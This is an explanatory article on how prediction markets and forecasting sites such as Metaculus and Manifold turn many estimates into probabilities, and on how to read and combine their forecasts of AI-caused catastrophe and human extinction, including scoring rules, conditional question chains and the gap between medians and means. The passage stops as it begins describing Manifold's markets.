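# AI catastrophe and extinction forecasts on prediction markets and forecasting platforms

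## How forecasting platforms arrive at a probability

Forecasting platforms are websites that combine many people's estimates of how likely a future event is into one public figure. Typical questions concern elections, economic data, wars or new technology, and most end within a few years. Since 2017, users have also put probabilities on human extinction, on artificial intelligence (AI) killing a tenth or more of humanity, and on technical milestones that might come before either. The meaning of a figure such as 2% depends on the site, because some sites collect stated beliefs and others run a market and read the probability off the price.

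Metaculus, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin created, involves no betting. Users move a slider to the probability they think is right, can revise it until the question closes, and receive a score once the outcome is clear. Any logged-in user can propose a question, but moderators choose which ones to publish and edit them. Only administrators can resolve a question, and they use its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding between YES and NO. They mark a question Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question's wording doesn't cover them. In both cases, nobody receives a score.

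Metaculus also annuls questions on which only one answer could realistically be confirmed. One such question was whether any prediction market would lose its users at least a million dollars before 2023. A news report could have established YES, but establishing NO would have taken an impractical amount of research. If Metaculus let such questions stand, alert forecasters would learn to raise their probabilities of YES, regardless of how likely they thought the event was.

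People on Manifold bet with a play currency called mana. New users start with 1,000 mana, which they cannot convert to cash. Anyone can open a market on almost anything, including their personal goals, and the creator decides how it resolves. Moderators overrule the creator only in exceptional circumstances. Markets on odd or distant events are therefore easy to find, but how carefully their rules are written depends on the creator. Moderators and staff can also cancel a market by resolving it as N/A. Traders then get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold at a profit has to return the profit. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example of a market that nobody can ever resolve.

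Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges where users trade with one another rather than against the house. The law limits what such exchanges may list.

### From a price to a probability

The betting sites all use the same basic contract, a share that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it does not. The unit is a dollar on Kalshi, a digital dollar on Polymarket, and one mana on Manifold.

Suppose that YES shares in an election market cost 50 cents and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. Each share pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so by her estimate a share is worth 60 cents on average, and she expects to make 10 cents on each one she buys. Her purchases, and those of others who agree with her, push the price up, and at 60 cents she has no reason to buy more. Someone who thinks the chance is 45% buys NO shares instead. The price settles where neither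 side expects to profit from further trades, which is why the sites present it as a probability. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives the example of a contract on an event with a 40% chance, which has an expected value of 40 cents.

Polymarket's *How are prices calculated* explains that if one user offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO, the exchange turns the combined dollar into one new share of each. One share will eventually be worth a dollar and the other nothing. Manifold matches a bet first against other users' standing offers, then against an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price from a pool of mana and changes the price with each purchase. When the pool is small, a single large bet can move the displayed probability a lot.

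The displayed figure can also be softer than it looks. On Polymarket it is the midpoint between the highest price anyone is offering to pay and the lowest at which anyone will sell. With a best bid of 34 cents and a best ask of 40, the page shows 37%, although a buyer pays 40. For unlikely events this matters more: a bid of 1 cent and an ask of 9 would appear as 5%, a price at which nobody has agreed to trade. (If the gap exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last traded price instead.)

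Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction market FAQ* argues that, over a long time scale, either a prediction market is at least as good as the best available expert or there is an easy way to get rich by betting on the expert's opinion whenever the market departs from it. The argument works well for elections, where bets settle regularly and better-informed traders accumulate money, but it depends on that regular settlement. A market price is also an average weighted by money, so a trader who stakes a thousand dollars counts for far more than one who stakes ten, whether or not she knows more.

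### Scoring stated beliefs

Metaculus has no market price, so it needs another way to get forecasters to report what they believe. A simple rule that gave them points equal to the probability they put on the actual outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely would expect to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points by reporting 80%, but 0.8 points by reporting 100%.

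A proper scoring rule removes this temptation: under it, forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* names the logarithmic score as the basis of all the site's scores. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it equals 0 for a correct forecast of 100% and falls without limit as that probability approaches 0. If a forecaster believes the chance of YES is q and reports p, her expected score is

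q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q. She gains by raising her report if p is below q and by lowering it if p is above q.

Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, which users found confusing, so Metaculus rescales them. On a yes-or-no question, its Baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. For the forecaster who believes the probability is 80%, Metaculus works out the choices as follows.

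| If she reports | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points if the event happens | +48 | +68 | +85 | +99 |
| Points if it does not | −74 | −132 | −232 | −564 |
| Average she expects | +24 | +28 | +21 | −34 |

The boldest forecast wins the most if the event happens, but the loss in the other case outweighs the gain.

Under a proper score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, but they lose little by misreporting a probability near zero. In the table, a forecaster who believes 80% and reports 90% loses between 6 and 7 points on average. By the same formula, one who believes 1% and reports 2% loses less than half a point, even though she has doubled her figure. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores partly because they are more sensitive below 10% and above 90% than the main alternative, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the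 outcome (counted as 1 or 0). These two examples support that claim. The loss from reporting 2% instead of 1% is a hundredth of the loss from reporting 90% instead of 80% under the Brier score, and about a fourteenth under the logarithmic score. Still, a great many questions must resolve before scores distinguish forecasters who are right about 1% events from those who overstate them twofold.

Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a user who thinks an event has one chance in 100,000 has to enter a figure at least a hundred times higher.

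Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open, which rewards people for forecasting early and updating when news arrives. It also computes a Peer score, the average difference between a user's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Peer scores on a question sum to zero. They determine how Metaculus divides the prize money in tournaments. Outside tournaments, users compete for medals and leaderboard places.

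### From many forecasts to one figure

People usually quote Metaculus's community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. To compute it, Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The community prediction is the value with half of the total weight on either side. On a question with 100 forecasters, the newest dozen carry about half the weight, so a burst of new forecasts can shift the figure even if most earlier users never update theirs. By default, Metaculus excludes forecasts by bots, and it hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones.

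To clear out stale opinions, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user reaffirms it or changes her settings. That is about five weeks on a question that runs for a year, but eight years on one that runs for eighty. Metaculus announced updates to the feature in June 2025, so the mix of active forecasters on a long-running question may have changed for reasons unrelated to the news.

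A few extreme users can't easily move a median, but for the same reason a median can hide a split among forecasters. If 51 people say 1% and 50 say 40%, all with equal weight, the median is 1%, although the mean is about 20%. Medians on separate questions can also be inconsistent with each other. In the discussion under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter warned against drawing conclusions from small differences between Metaculus questions on the same topic, because different users forecast on each.

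Older articles sometimes quote the Metaculus Prediction instead of the community prediction. Metaculus calculated it from the same users' forecasts, but weighted them by past performance and then extremised the result, pushing it towards 0% or 100% to correct for systematic human biases. To see it on open questions, users once had to reach a certain level and spend tachyons, the site's internal currency. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 (lower is better), according to Metaculus. The site has treated the Metaculus Prediction as deprecated since November 2024 and keeps it only as a record in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer.

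### Four outcomes, four numbers

Readers can't interpret a probability, even an honest and well-aggregated one, without knowing the exact event it refers to. Forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction refer to at least four different events, which headlines tend to conflate.

A long-running series of Metaculus questions defines a *catastrophe* as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. *Near-extinction* is a catastrophe that also reduces the population by at least 95% within 25 years. *Extinction* means that no humans are left, although some questions count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People may survive the second kind, and the standard example is a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

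Imagine a forecaster who pictures 1,000 ways the rest of the century might go, all equally likely in her view. The numbers are invented.

| What happens by 2100 | Cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The population falls by more than 10% but less than 95% within five years, then recovers | 80 |
| It falls by more than 95% within five years, and the survivors rebuild | 15 |
| Everyone dies within five years | 5 |
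| No mass death, but humanity permanently loses its prospects | 20 |
| None of these | 880 |

When asked for the probability of a catastrophe, she adds the first three rows and answers 10%. She gives 2% for near-extinction, 0.5% for extinction, and 2.5% for an existential catastrophe, which includes the fourth row but excludes cases where the survivors rebuild. Her highest answer is twenty times her lowest, though her beliefs are the same throughout. If 3 of the 15 cases in the second row would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, the looser definition of extinction raises that answer from 0.5% to 0.8%.

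Some platforms approach the rarer outcomes through conditional questions, which count only if another event happens first. Metaculus builds these in pairs from two existing questions, a parent and a child. For example, if the parent is whether it will rain today and the child is whether it will rain tomorrow, users forecast tomorrow's rain twice, once assuming it rains today and once assuming it doesn't. If it does rain today, Metaculus annuls the forecast that assumed no rain and later scores the other like an ordinary question.

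The forecaster with the 1,000 futures would put the chance of near-extinction, given a catastrophe, at 20%, because 20 of her 100 catastrophes end in near-extinction. Her overall probability of near-extinction is 2%, which is that 20% multiplied by the 10% chance of a catastrophe. A reader who mistakes the 20% for the overall probability overestimates it by a factor of ten.

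## The Ragnarök questions on Metaculus

In October 2018 Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded the AI research institute Epoch AI, began a series of Metaculus questions on global catastrophes. He named it after Ragnarök, the destruction of the world in Norse myth. The definitions of catastrophe and near-extinction given above come from this series. Besiroglu split the probability that AI will kill most of humanity into several questions, each conditional on the one before, so readers have to multiply the answers together to get it.

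The first question in the chain is Besiroglu's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), question 1493 on Metaculus. Forecasters estimate the chance of such a fall, from any cause, within any five-year period. From a population of about 8.2 billion, that would be a fall of more than 800 million. In a later essay, *A Global Catastrophe This Century* (2022), Besiroglu wrote that this was at least 40 times the death toll of COVID-19, based on estimates from *The Economist*. In August 2025, the community prediction was 35%, from 398 forecasters.

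Two days after that question opened, Besiroglu added one on AI's share of the risk, number 1495, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018). Supposing that a global catastrophe does occur, forecasters estimate the chance that an "artificial intelligence failure-mode" will be the cause, a phrase much harder to pin down than a population count. The answer in August 2025 was 28%, from 410 forecasters. (By June 2026 Metaculus had 468 forecasters on the question and a figure of 25%.)

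The near-extinction question, number 2513, followed on Metaculus in January 2019. Forecasters assume that an AI catastrophe has happened and estimate the chance that it reduces the population by 95% or more. Besiroglu's definition allows 25 years for this, so most of the deaths could come long after the initial disaster. A 95% loss from today's population would leave around 400 million people alive, and Metaculus asks about complete extinction separately. In August 2025 the community prediction for near-extinction, given an AI catastrophe, was 22%. By that October, 299 people had made forecasts.

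Besiroglu's series also has a question about timing, number 2805: *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), when will it happen? In October 2025, the median answer from 164 forecasters on Metaculus was April 2036, with a quarter of the probability before September 2029 and a quarter after December 2051. The question has forecasters assume that a catastrophe happens, so the median is not a forecast that AI will cause one in 2036. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance can still answer 2036.

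Unless a catastrophe comes first, the population question stays open until 1 January 2100.

### Multiplying the chain

For a single forecaster, the arithmetic is exact. If C is a global catastrophe by 2100, A is the event that AI causes it, and N is the death of 95% or more of humanity as a result, then

P(C and A and N) = P(C) × P(A given C) × P(N given C and A).

This holds whether or not the events influence one another, because each factor already assumes the ones before it. With the community predictions of August 2025, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 comes to

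0.35 × 0.28 = 0.098, or about 9.8%,

and the chance that AI brings about near-extinction comes to

0.098 × 0.22 = 0.0216, or about 2.2%.

The median date on the timing question was April 2036, so half of the 9.8% would fall before then. That gives roughly a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within about ten years of the forecasts.

These products are useful as a rough guide to what Metaculus users believe. However, the formula applies to one person's probabilities, while each factor here is a median over many people, and medians don't multiply in the same way. In the table below, six invented forecasters in two groups of three answer the same questions.

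| Forecaster | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause, if so | 95% die, if so | Her or his chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 54% | 60% | 19.4% |
| Ben | 35% | 13% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Chloe | 10% | 28% | 22% | 0.6% |
| | | | | |
| Dev | 60% | 28% | 22% | 3.7% |
| Eva | 35% | 54% | 60% | 11.3% |
| Finn | 10% | 13% | 5% | 0.07% |

Both groups have medians of 35%, 28% and 22% on the three questions, the same as on Metaculus in August 2025, so multiplying the medians gives 2.2% for each group. But the median member of Ana's group puts the overall probability at 0.6%, and the median member of Eva's group puts it at 3.7%. The two groups gave the same nine answers, distributed differently among their members. Metaculus shows the public the median on each question, which isn't enough to work out which answers came from the same person.

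Multiplying the medians would be safe if forecasters ranked in the same order, from highest estimate to lowest, on every question. That may be partly true of the two AI questions, since someone who expects AI to cause the catastrophe may also expect it to be unusually deadly. But a forecaster who mainly fears nuclear war would give a high probability of a catastrophe and a low probability that AI would be its cause.

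The average belief is higher still, at 6.8% in Ana's invented group and 5.0% in Eva's. So a reader could defend several answers to what the group thinks, and 2.2% is not the median or the average of either group.

The problem is worse on Metaculus than in the table because the same people don't answer every question. The two questions from October 2018 have around 400 forecasters each, and the near-extinction question has about 100 fewer. A user who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd may not bother to estimate how deadly one would be, which would leave that question to people who take the premise more seriously. Besiroglu similarly worried that, across the whole series, the people most concerned about global catastrophes are more likely to forecast on them and to keep their forecasts up to date. Frequent updating increases their influence on the community prediction.

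### How far forecasters disagree

Metaculus shows both the median forecast and the range containing the middle half of the weighted forecasts. For AI's share of catastrophes, the median in August 2025 was 28% and the range ran from 13% to 54%. At 13%, AI would be a less likely cause than engineered diseases or nuclear war, while at 54% it would be more likely than all other causes combined. A quarter of the weight was below 13% and another quarter was above 54%.

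With the other two figures fixed, an AI share of 13% would lower the chance of near-extinction from AI to 1.0%, and a share of 54% would raise it to 4.2%. The population question had an even wider range, from 10% to 60%. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 1.3% with both questions at the low end and 32% with both at the high end, so a single figure like 9.8% can conceal a lot of disagreement. These two results aren't the limits of the middle half for the product, because forecasters who were low on one question may have been high on the other.

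Such a range shows how much forecasters disagree. Adding forecasters won't bring the existing ones closer together, whereas the margin of error in an opinion poll shrinks as the pollster interviews more people. The middle of the range may also have few supporters. In autumn 2024, when 368 people had forecast on AI's share, the median was 35.0% and the mean 40.2%, according to Metaculus' histogram data, which suggests that a group with high estimates was pulling the average up.

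The near-extinction question is the least stable part of the chain. In October 2024, with 226 forecasters, the median was 68%. Later that year, with 241, it was 45%, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 13% to 86%. When forecasts are this spread out, few may lie near the median, so a small number of new or withdrawn ones can move it a long way. Multiplying the October 2024 figures through the chain gives about 7.5% for near-extinction, more than three times the August 2025 result, and most of the difference comes from this question.

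### The rival causes

Besiroglu treated other dangers the same way as AI, with one question on each danger's share of catastrophes and another on how likely that kind of catastrophe is to kill 95% of humanity. The shares come from Metaculus questions on biotechnology, nuclear war, "other risks", climate change or geoengineering, natural pandemics and nanotechnology.

| Cause | Share of catastrophes | Forecasters on the share | Date | Chance that 95% die, if it happens |
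|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI failure | 28% | 410 | August 2025 | 22% |
| Biotechnology or bioengineered organisms | 23% | 222 | July 2025 | 7% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 272 | mid-2025 | 5% |
| "Other risks" | 20.6% | 33 | October 2025 | 23.9% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 279 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 72 | early 2025 | 1% |
| Nanotechnology failure | 2% | 182 | October 2025 | 49% |

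The figures in the last column have the same dates, except the one for natural pandemics, which is from October 2025 and came from only 21 forecasters. Some of the others also came from small groups, with 34 forecasters for "other risks" and 82 for nanotechnology. The figure for nuclear war came from 196 forecasters.

AI leads biotechnology and nuclear war by at most six points in the share column, which is much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. AI stands out more in the last column, where forecasters consider an AI catastrophe three or four times as likely as a biotechnological or nuclear one to lead to near-extinction.

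The shares add up to about 115%. This isn't necessarily an error, because two separate catastrophes could happen before 2100. One commenter on Besiroglu's post *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gave the example of a nuclear war in 2030 and a bioengineered disaster in 2060. A single catastrophe could also have two causes, for example if an AI system designed the virus responsible.

The shares may also add up to more than 100% because the questions were not all written at the same time. Five of the seven share questions date from October 2018, and their shares total 85%, which leaves 15% for everything else. Besiroglu opened the question on "other risks" only in December 2021, and his February 2021 summary also left out natural pandemics. Forecasters now give those two causes a combined share of nearly 30%, but users who answered the older questions don't have to lower their forecasts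 to make room.

The excess matters to anyone who adds up the causes to get a total risk. Multiplying each row's share by its last column and by the 35% chance of any catastrophe, then adding the results, gives a 5.2% chance of near-extinction. A separate Metaculus question covers whether a global catastrophe, if one happens from any cause, would kill 95% or more of humanity. Its forecast was 10% in August 2025, which gives 3.5% when multiplied by the same 35%. Scaling the shares down proportionally to total 100% lowers the 5.2% only to 4.6%, which is still inconsistent with 3.5%.

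In the community's forecasts, AI accounts for 2.2 points of the 5.2% near-extinction risk, and the residual category, "other risks", accounts for 1.7. Because the residual figure is almost as large and comes from 33 or 34 forecasters, these forecasts are weak evidence for any claim about how far AI stands above the other dangers.

In his 2022 essay, Besiroglu tested whether overlap between causes would distort such a total. He got 3.67% by adding the near-extinction risks as if no two could happen together, and 3.64% by assuming they were independent. He also noted that the total must be at least as large as the biggest single risk, AI at 2.6%, so his sum could be too high by at most about one percentage point. His reasoning is sound for overlap between rare events, which is tiny. But he took each cause's probability as given, so his check wouldn't reveal an error in the shares themselves.

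### Besiroglu's weighted estimates

Besiroglu's essay and his forum post use the now-retired Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with good records, so his best-known figures differ from the community predictions above. The most recent table in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* dates from 24 September 2023, when the series had around 5,000 predictions.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Near-extinction by 2100 |
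|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Other risks | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.62% | no figure |
| Nanotechnology | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Besiroglu's 3.39% figure is the overall chance of near-extinction from AI and already includes the multiplication by 6.16%.

The weighted chance of an AI catastrophe is lower than in the August 2025 chain (6.16% against 9.8%), but the chance of near-extinction from AI is higher (3.39% against 2.2%). This is because the weighted figures imply a 55% chance that an AI catastrophe leads to near-extinction, while the community's answer in August 2025 was 22%. The passage of time could explain that whole gap, so it isn't good evidence that forecasters with better records expected a deadlier catastrophe. The figures are nearly two years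 apart, and the ordinary community prediction on that question was still 68% in October 2024.

The discussion under the post includes a fairer comparison, with both aggregates taken at the same time, in May 2021. The community prediction for a catastrophe of any kind was then about 24%. A Metaculus employee replied that the weighted prediction was lower than that but higher than 14%, the sum of the probabilities for the separate causes in Besiroglu's table.

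The method probably also partly explains the zeros for climate change. In August 2025, community forecasters gave climate change or geoengineering 10% of a 35% risk, or 3.5%, whereas Besiroglu's table gives it less than one chance in 10,000. The extremising step in the Metaculus Prediction, which moved small probabilities closer to zero, would widen this gap. A probability of 0.00% for any disaster over three quarters of a century also implies more certainty than forecasters could have justified by their results on questions that resolved within a few years.

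Besiroglu published the post on 10 February 2021 and updated the numbers in June 2022 and September 2023, but he left some older sentences around the table unchanged. The post still gives totals of about 17% for catastrophe and about 1.9% for near-extinction. The near-extinction total is inconsistent with the new table, which gives 3.39% for AI alone. If the causes are independent, as the post assumes, the September 2023 rows combine to about 12.2% for catastrophe and 3.65% for near-extinction.

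The 1.9% matches the June 2022 table, but the 17% matches neither that table nor the one that replaced it. The post also still names nuclear war and bioengineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a major catastrophe. That was true in the first version, which put each at 4.18% and AI at 3.99%, but AI ranked first by June 2022. Besiroglu's caption adds to the confusion by describing the June 2022 figures as those from when he first posted.

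Even two sets of his figures from the same month differ. He put near-extinction from AI at 1.56% in the post on 19 June 2022 and at 2.6%, two thirds higher, in the essay on 29 June, using the weighted predictions both times. It isn't clear what changed in between. Anyone quoting "the Metaculus forecast" for that month could cite either number.

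## Metaculus questions that ask about extinction directly

On some Metaculus questions, users forecast extinction directly, so there is no need to multiply probabilities from a chain of questions. The most active is jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), question 578, which covers extinction from any cause and stays open until January 2100. In October 2025, it had about 1,800 forecasters and a community prediction of 1%.

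Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 57 or so of 1,800 forecasts carry half the total weight behind the 1%. This may be why the figure went from 1% in January 2025 to 0.3% in mid-July, 0.5% later that month and 1% again by October. The highest of these figures is more than three times the lowest, though the changes would barely show on a chart running from 0% to 100%.

In January 2025, the middle half of the forecasts on Metaculus ran from 0.1% to 8%. The site doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%, so about a quarter of the forecasts, by weight, were at or very near the minimum. Some of those forecasters may think the risk is far below 0.1%.

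The second question, lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024, number 27035), covers only a fall that would not have happened without AI. It could resolve YES even if a few thousand people survived. In late October 2025, it had 76 forecasters and a community prediction of 2%.

The forecast for AI alone was therefore twice the forecast for all causes together. One person could consistently hold both views only if they believed that somebody would still be alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI cuts humanity below 5,000. The two groups of forecasters more probably disagree.

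### The conflict Dickens found

The blogger Michael Dickens wrote in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* (2025) that he more or less believes whatever Metaculus or Manifold shows on most subjects, but not on existential risk, because the Metaculus figures seemed to contradict each other. Question 578 stood at 0.3%. By his account, the Ragnarök series implied that the chance of the population falling by more than 95% before 2100 was 12.16% using the community predictions and 3.66% using the Metaculus Prediction. These figures are about 40 and 12 times the forecast on Question 578.

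The 3.66% and the 12.16% both seem to come from Besiroglu's September 2023 table, which uses the Metaculus Prediction throughout. The table's near-extinction column adds up to 3.66%, and the combined chance of catastrophe calculated above from the table, about 12.2%, is 12.16% before rounding. These matches could be a coincidence. If they aren't, 12.16% is the chance of losing a tenth of humanity, and it doesn't come from the community predictions. The 3.66% would also have been nearly two years old when Dickens compared it with the 0.3%.

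A reader called skmmcj replied to Dickens on 25 July 2025 with the community predictions at the time. The chance of near-extinction from any cause was 3.5%, the same as in the August figures above, and question 578 had risen to 0.5%. These figures differ by a factor of seven, but skmmcj pointed out that they needn't contradict each other. They are consistent if a forecaster thinks that a disaster that kills 95% of people has a 14% chance of killing the rest.

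### From 95% dead to everyone dead

Metaculus question 8103, *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below 400 million* (2021), covers almost exactly that step. Forecasters assume that the population falls that far by 2100. Their forecast was 30% in December 2024, 29% at the start of October 2025 and 22% later that month.

Multiplying each estimate of a 95% loss by the lowest and highest of these answers turns it into an estimate of extinction.

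| Chance of a 95% loss by 2100 | Extinction, using 22% | Extinction, using 30% | Question 578 at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.16% (Dickens, July 2025) | 2.68% | 3.65% | 0.3% |
| 3.66% (Dickens, July 2025) | 0.81% | 1.10% | 0.3% |
| 3.5% (skmmcj, July 2025) | 0.77% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| 3.3% (October 2025) | 0.73% | 0.99% | 1% |

With skmmcj's figures, accounting for the difference between near-extinction and extinction reduces the gap from a factor of seven to at most two. By October 2025, when the catastrophe forecast was 33%, no gap remained. Only the 12.16% figure still differs widely from the rest.

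The agreement is less impressive than it looks because it depends on very few people. Question 8103 had 44 forecasters, and the question on whether a catastrophe of any kind would kill 95% of humanity had 43, according to Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020). The middle half of the answers on 8103 ran from 8% to 50% in early October. Multiplying that range by a 3.5% chance of near-extinction gives 0.3% to 1.75%, so almost any figure that question 578 showed during 2025 would have been consistent with it.

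The deadlines also differ slightly. The 20 years in question 8103 can run past 2100, while question 578 counts only extinction before 2100. This probably matters little, at least for AI. On another Metaculus question, 71 forecasters estimated when the last person would die if AI caused human extinction before 2300. In October 2025, their median estimate was February 2046, with a 75% probability that the death would come by 2086.

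For AI, the chance that near-extinction leads to extinction may be much higher than 22% or 30%. A hostile AI system could keep looking for survivors, whereas a nuclear war would end and leave them to cope with the aftermath. In *Forecasting thread existential risk*, an earlier online discussion, one participant started from a Metaculus community forecast of 7.5% for AI killing more than 95% of people and put the chance of it killing everyone at 6%. Those figures imply an 80% chance of extinction if AI kills more than 95% of people.

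Applying 80% to the August 2025 Ragnarök figure for near-extinction from AI, 2.2%, gives 1.8%, close to the 2% on lbiii's question. Applying 22% gives only 0.5%. The two AI forecasts are therefore consistent if near-extinction from AI is unusually likely to end in full extinction. But the extinction risk from AI alone would then be higher than the 1% on question 578, which covers all causes, so the first explanation fits the totals well but the AI forecasts poorly.

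### Different forecasters

Besiroglu's worry about who chooses to forecast on these questions also applies here, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere raised it in a reply to Dickens. The background text of question 578 includes a similar warning about an informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, where the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%. The warning is that few people attend such a conference unless they already think the risk is high.

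Selection of this kind would push the Ragnarök figures up relative to question 578, which attracts many casual users. The size of this effect is hard to measure. The closest test is to compare the two direct questions, since extinction and a fall in population below 5,000 are nearly the same outcome. In January 2025, both community predictions were 1%, although one question had 1,285 forecasters and the other had 44. By October the predictions differed by a factor of two. A difference in crowds could easily explain what remained of the gap in skmmcj's figures. This comparison gives no reason to think that such a difference could produce a factor of 12, let alone 40, but it is weak evidence about the people who answer the Ragnarök questions.

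### Carelessness with small probabilities

People are bad at expressing tiny probabilities as percentages. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran a large tournament on existential risks in 2022, tested this on members of the public. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when they gave odds such as 1 in 10,000 instead of percentages. Regular Metaculus users have more practice, but they also enter percentages, and hardly any of the questions they have practised on concern events with a chance of one in a thousand.

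For years, Metaculus forecasters couldn't enter a probability below 1%. According to a reply under *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus*, the site once accepted only whole percentages from 1% to 99%. A community prediction of 1% from that period means that at least half of the weight was on the lowest answer available.

A minimum makes the direct forecast too high, so it can't explain why question 578 was below the chain. Carelessness in the chain is a better candidate, because errors in the same direction multiply. Someone who believes that three steps each have a 10% chance should put the overall risk at 0.1%. If she enters 20% for each step, a difference she might hardly notice, her implied risk is 0.8%, eight times higher. To make the same error on the direct question, she would have to enter 0.8% instead of 0.1%, and she might well notice the mistake.

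Dickens also quotes Linch, a heavy user of Metaculus in 2020, who thought people were poorly calibrated on these questions and that one of Linch's own comments had arguably changed the community's estimates by about 10%. Some users have joked, perhaps seriously, about entering low numbers because nobody will collect points after an extinction. Doing so would lower question 578 more than the conditional questions, so it would affect the gap in the same direction as the errors in the chain. None of this evidence shows how much of the July 2025 gap came from carelessness.

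### A median of 1% and a mean of 19%

The choice of average can matter more than any of these explanations. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1% for the 44 forecasts on lbiii's question.

The median and mean show how divided those forecasters were. Half of the forecasts were at 1% or below and could add at most half a percentage point to the mean, so the other half had to average at least 37%. Two hypothetical groups of 44 people show how this could happen. In one, 35 people forecast 1% and nine forecast 90%. In the other, 26 people forecast 1% and 18 forecast 45%. Both groups have a median of 1% and a mean of about 19%, but nobody in either group thinks the risk is close to 19%.

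Such a crowd is split between a majority who more or less dismiss the scenario and a minority who take it very seriously, which suggests a disagreement about what advanced AI would be like. The median reflects the larger group's view. If nine people who say 45% joined the second invented crowd, the median would jump from 1% to 45%, while the mean would rise only from 19% to 23%. The median can therefore stay at 1% through a large shift in opinion, or jump after a small one.

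The mean was also far above the median at about the same time on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where 70 forecasters had a median of 1.0% and a mean of 13.2%. Not every remote question has such a large gap. On Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE*, which assumes that the population has fallen below 400 million without going extinct, the median was 65.9% and the mean 60.4%.

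The median limits the damage from bad entries. On a question with 44 forecasters, one prankster who enters 99% instead of 1% raises the mean by more than two points but usually doesn't change the median. Eight pranksters could produce almost all of the mean of 19.1%, but so could eight people who sincerely believe that AI will kill nearly everyone, and the averages don't show which it was. In the discussion under *Metaculus and medians*, one commenter observed that giving each user one vote and taking the median mostly excludes pranksters. The drawback is that someone with excellent grounds for an unusual view counts no more than someone who is guessing, whereas in a market she could bet more.

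*Metaculus and medians* itself puts the case against, using a question about the number of monkeypox infections. The community prediction was 248,000, yet the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million. For a reader who wants to know how many infections to expect on average, the post argues, the headline figure was four to seven times too low. Monkeypox forecasters were uncertain about a quantity, whereas the split on lbiii's question is between people, but a similar argument applies. Suppose a reader has no idea which of n forecasters is right and gives each of them an equal chance. The probability she should then adopt is

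P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n,

which is the mean. If she takes the median instead, she treats the minority as almost certainly wrong.

A few extremely low forecasts can pull the geometric mean, the nth root of the n forecasts multiplied together, below the median. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the averages using 163 forecasts of AI-caused extinction from FRI's 2022 tournament, leaving out seven forecasts of exactly zero, which would have made the geometric mean zero. The median was an annual risk of 0.013%, the mean 0.12% and the geometric mean 0.0055%. Over the 78 years to the end of 2100, these annual rates compound to about 1%, 9% and 0.4%. The mean is thus more than twenty times the geometric mean, and the median is again about 1%.

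The median is the right choice for describing the typical Metaculus user. It is harder to defend as an estimate of the risk, because it gives almost no weight to a large minority whom nobody has shown to be wrong. The mean has the opposite weakness on a question with a few dozen forecasters, because a handful of frivolous entries could account for most of it. Question 578 is less exposed to that problem, and its January 2025 range sets a minimum for its mean. A quarter of the weight was at 8% or more and another quarter was between 1% and 8%, so the mean must have been at least 2.3%, more than twice the published figure.

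## Manifold's play-money markets on AI wiping out humanity

Manifold users have created markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity, with nearly the same wording but different deadlines. Martin Randall created *Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?*, and James Dillard created the version for 2100. Other markets have deadlines of 2060, 2080 and 2150, and Nick Allen added one for each century from 2200 to 3000, though few people have traded on those.

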